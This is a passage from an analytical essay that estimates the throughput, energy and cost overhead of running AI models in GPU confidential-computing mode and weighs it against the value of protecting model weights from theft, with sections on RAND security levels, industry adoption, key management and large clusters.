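The argument that overhead would block adoption depends on those extra GPUs being hard to get. In November 2026, NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that customers renewing multiyear Hopper GPU rentals had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, and that B300 rental rates had risen more than 60% since the chip's introduction (Observer, *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips*, 2026). In such a market, a laboratory may not find 15,000 spare GPUs at a reasonable price, and the overhead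 then reduces what it can train or sell.

The shortage isn't universal. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* describes falling prices for leased GPUs in some regions. A laboratory might hesitate to put its weights in a distant data center run by someone else, but CC mode would make this less risky. It could therefore give the laboratory access to more chips, even though each chip would do less work.

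Where electricity is scarcer than chips, the loss can be smaller, because a waiting GPU draws less power. In Confidential.ai's test of Qwen3-8B with unmodified SGLang and 64 requests, CC mode reduced throughput by 39%, but the GPU's power draw fell from 687 to 543 W. Each token therefore took 29% more GPU energy. A site with a fixed power budget for its GPUs and enough spare GPUs to use all of it would lose 23% of its output instead of 39%. The paper reports that CC mode doesn't affect energy use, which is true of energy per token for Nemotron but not in this test.

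### The same losses as a delay

The reply is that computing gets cheaper so quickly that a small loss soon disappears. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) put the yearly fall in the price of a given AI capability at a factor of five at the low end. A laboratory that loses a fraction L of its throughput pays 1 / (1 − L) times as much per token, and the price falls by that factor in

delay in years = ln(1 / (1 − L)) / ln(5).

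The table gives the delay at this rate and at two others, to show how much the result depends on it.

| Throughput loss | Price falls 3 times a year | Price falls 5 times a year | Price falls 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 days | 7 days | 5 days |
| 13% | 46 days | 32 days | 22 days |
| 30% | 119 days | 81 days | 57 days |

At a factor of five per year, a 3% loss is equivalent to waiting a week, and a 30% loss to waiting 11 to 12 weeks. Token prices have recently fallen at a similar rate. Kress said they had dropped nearly 60% since May, which is a factor of about 2.5 in roughly six months, or about six per year if that continued. But this is the price per token, not the price of a given capability, and the mix of models behind it may have changed.

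The true delay is probably longer than the middle column suggests, because prices can fall when sellers accept thinner profit margins. Only better chips, software and models increase the output of a laboratory's GPUs.

The protected laboratory also stays a week or 11 weeks behind on cost for as long as the percentage loss remains the same, because competitors without protection benefit from the same improvements. Whether this matters depends on how close the competition is. A week is hard to notice, but 11 weeks could be most of one laboratory's lead over another.

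The comparison doesn't hold for a firm that can't buy enough chips at any price. It has to turn customers away or postpone experiments, and cheaper computing next year won't bring those customers back. For this firm, a better measure of the overhead is the number of extra GPUs in the first table, or the added training time if it can't get them.

Even so, an overhead of a few per cent is small compared with other changes that laboratories already accept. A 3% loss of throughput raises the cost per token by 3.1%, and a 30% loss raises it by 43%. Renters of B300s have accepted a price increase of more than 60%, which raises the cost per token by the same proportion. These higher rents show that customers will pay much more for computing, but they also make each lost GPU-hour more expensive.

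### The value of the weights

The overhead also has to be compared with what a theft of the weights would cost. VentureBeat cites Epoch AI research showing that the cost of training frontier models has grown 2.4-fold per year since 2016. By that measure, the weights on each server are becoming more expensive to reproduce. The owner still has the weights after a theft, so its loss comes from competitors who can use the model without paying to develop it.

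A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 billion a year on computing and would lose $10 billion if someone stole its best model. Both figures are invented, and only their ratio affects the result. Protection pays for itself if

reduction in the yearly chance of theft ≥ extra computing cost / cost of a theft.

A 3% loss costs about $310 million a year, so protection has to lower the yearly chance of theft by 3.1 percentage points to justify the expense. A 13% loss requires a reduction of 15 points, and a 30% loss requires 43 points. A laboratory that takes the threat from foreign intelligence services seriously could believe that protection lowers the chance by 3.1 points. A 43-point reduction is implausible unless theft is almost certain without protection and unlikely with it.

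This leaves out two benefits. A stolen model could help its new owner harm people who have no stake in the laboratory's profits, so society may value protection more than the laboratory does. Protection can also bring in customers who would otherwise refuse to send their data.

Encrypted memory blocks only some of the ways an attacker could get the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives the example of insecure backups, which could expose the weights even if the inference servers protect them well.

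### What security guidance recommends

The research institute RAND defines five security levels in its report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models whose theft would be dangerous. Security at these levels should withstand attackers ranging from state-sponsored groups to the most capable nation-states. According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for weights at these levels when it is available. The summary gives no limit on the acceptable overhead.

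RAND asks for three assurances:

- the TEE protects against physical attacks;
- the key that encrypts the weights is created and kept inside the TEE;
- the TEE runs only code that someone has specified in advance, audited and signed.

Current GPUs only partly meet the first requirement, because Hopper's HBM is unencrypted and Blackwell's probably is too. The 3% loss therefore reflects only the protection now on sale, which may be less than RAND asks for. Full protection would also require encrypting and authenticating HBM, which is estimated to reduce decode throughput by about 1% with large tagged blocks and 11% with small ones.

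Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave training and the links between accelerators out of scope, which are the two areas with the most uncertain overhead.

They describe two ways to protect a dangerous model before it reaches the inference servers. The laboratory can train it inside a TEE, or it can train on ordinary servers with tighter security, encrypt the finished weights for the inference TEE, and destroy the unencrypted copy. The second way avoids any slowdown in training, but the weights are readable on the cluster throughout the run.

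### Who uses confidential inference

Several companies have adopted CC mode or announced plans to, mostly where the owner of the weights or the user's data doesn't control the machine. SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, works with the server maker Dell to protect its weights on Blackwell GPUs at customers' sites, according to NVIDIA. The speech-recognition company Deepgram does the same for its voice models with the security company Fortanix. Google offers its Gemini models on customers' premises in CC mode on Blackwell GPUs, and NVIDIA says this protects both the customer's prompts and the model.

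Comparing performance with an unprotected server is misleading when a developer won't give a customer its weights unprotected, because the developer wouldn't deploy the model there without protection. Even a 30% performance loss may then be acceptable.

Other services use the technology mainly to protect users' data. Apple runs some requests from its devices on servers it calls Private Cloud Compute and, according to an NVIDIA announcement, is extending the system to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's cloud. Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, offers a confidential version of its hosting service. Cohere's *Security Model* states that the design protects prompts and responses even from the infrastructure's operator. Meta has described Private Processing, a similar system for AI features in WhatsApp that combines TEEs with public logs of the software they run, according to a third-party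 summary on sysdesign-wiki.

Cloud providers are also preparing to host frontier models this way. In October 2026, NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal for dedicated servers in other companies' data centers. The Chinese news site 界面新闻, in *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), lists Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the providers that support NVIDIA's confidential computing, and reports that Cohere plans to add the bare-metal option to its hosting service. Not all the listed providers offer the protection to customers yet. CoreWeave says only that it "intends" to, starting with selected bare-metal servers.

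Anthropic has gone further in public than OpenAI, announcing in 2025 that it was "researching and building" confidential inference and naming the security of its model weights as a main reason. Its partner Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular, describes their joint paper as the result of a research collaboration on the design and its security risks. Neither statement means that Claude runs in CC mode today.

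A forum post, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, puts the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027 at about 70%. This is one person's forecast, but it is consistent with cloud providers' investment.

None of these announcements concerns the training of a frontier model. OpenAI probably didn't train GPT-6 Astra in CC mode. NVIDIA describes Oracle clusters of the kind OpenAI used as racks of 72 GPUs, and 界面新闻 didn't report the extension of confidential computing to Grace Blackwell racks until October 2026, after the model's release. But laboratories publish little about their security, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence about what they do internally.

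### Software, debugging and keys

Difficulty profiling GPU work may deter a laboratory more than the loss of speed. In CC mode, NVIDIA's usual profiler can't trace what runs on the GPU, because a detailed trace could reveal protected data. Confidential.ai's researchers had to switch the GPU to a debug mode to time individual commands. That mode slowed the GPU further, and they excluded those runs from their throughput results.

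The delays that matter most appear only in confidential computing (CC) mode, where profiling tools work least well. Engineers can profile the same model on an unprotected server, but they won't see those delays there. This would hinder a laboratory that changes its serving software every week more than a company that installs a finished product.

Faults can also be mistaken for overhead. Confidential.ai found that earlier programs could leave a confidential GPU in a bad state, where it showed full utilization but ran more slowly. One early test measured a 16% loss for a workload whose actual loss was 2%. Rebooting fixed the problem, which the paper describes as a benchmarking difficulty rather than one of normal operation. Still, an operator with thousands of GPUs would want a reliable way to detect it.

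NVIDIA promises that companies can move any model into a protected enclave without changing code, but the FAQ on the same page limits this to "many supported workloads". One release of the confidential computing (CC) software also requires recent drivers and firmware, and a CPU with Intel's TDX or AMD's equivalent (NVIDIA), so an older server may need a new processor before its GPUs can use CC mode.

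Managing the encryption keys is another problem. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to keep the key that decrypts the weights:

- The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient. An attacker who takes over the laboratory's administrator account could edit the access policy and decrypt the weights.
- A key server on the laboratory's own machine avoids this risk, but the laboratory has to build it securely, connect it over an outside network, and make it check correctly that each TEE is genuine.
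- A key server inside the TEE keeps the key from ever leaving. It is the only option that meets RAND's requirement for SL4 and SL5, but some TEEs can't store data permanently, so the service has to keep running or it loses its keys.

The code inside the TEE needs similar care because it has to decrypt the weights. Encrypted memory doesn't help if a bug in that code lets someone copy the weights out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that all parties be able to inspect the source code and rebuild the program to get exactly the same file. They also recommend removing as much third-party software as possible, which is difficult for a language-model server because it typically depends on Python, PyTorch and many other libraries. Every update changes the program's fingerprint, so the laboratory must approve the new version before the key server will release the key to it.

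### Large clusters and mixed chips

Until recently, a protected group could have at most eight GPUs. Observer reports that Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud already run Vera Rubin racks, which extend protection to 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat reports that these racks encrypt every bus and the whole NVLink network. A group of this size should be large enough for most inference, but a training run on 100,000 GPUs would still have to exchange data between about 1,400 such racks.

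The lack of a direct route between servers wastes more bandwidth as networks get faster. Oracle plans to offer an eight-GPU Rubin server with 6.4 terabits per second of RDMA networking, or 100 GB per second for each GPU, according to NVIDIA. If CC mode still sent this traffic through the CPU at about 10 GB per second, it would use only a tenth of that bandwidth. Supporting direct encrypted access therefore matters more for confidential training than removing the last few per cent of overhead inside each server.

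The laboratory must also protect data that leaves the TEE. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* notes that confidential containers, which run Kubernetes workloads inside TEEs, don't cover network or storage security outside the TEE. Training checkpoints contain all the weights, so the laboratory has to encrypt them itself and restrict who can decrypt them.

Many laboratories also use more than one kind of chip. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both have mixed fleets and that Google's TPUs don't yet support confidential computing. The TPU claim needs checking against Google's current products, because chip support changes quickly and the source is a personal newsletter. Even if that claim is wrong, a thief can choose the least protected chip when a laboratory copies the same weights to several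 kinds.

The laboratory could restrict its most valuable model to chips with full protection, but then it couldn't use the rest of its fleet to serve that model. If the unsuitable chips made up 20% of its capacity, the loss would be several times the 3% that CC mode takes on a well-configured server.
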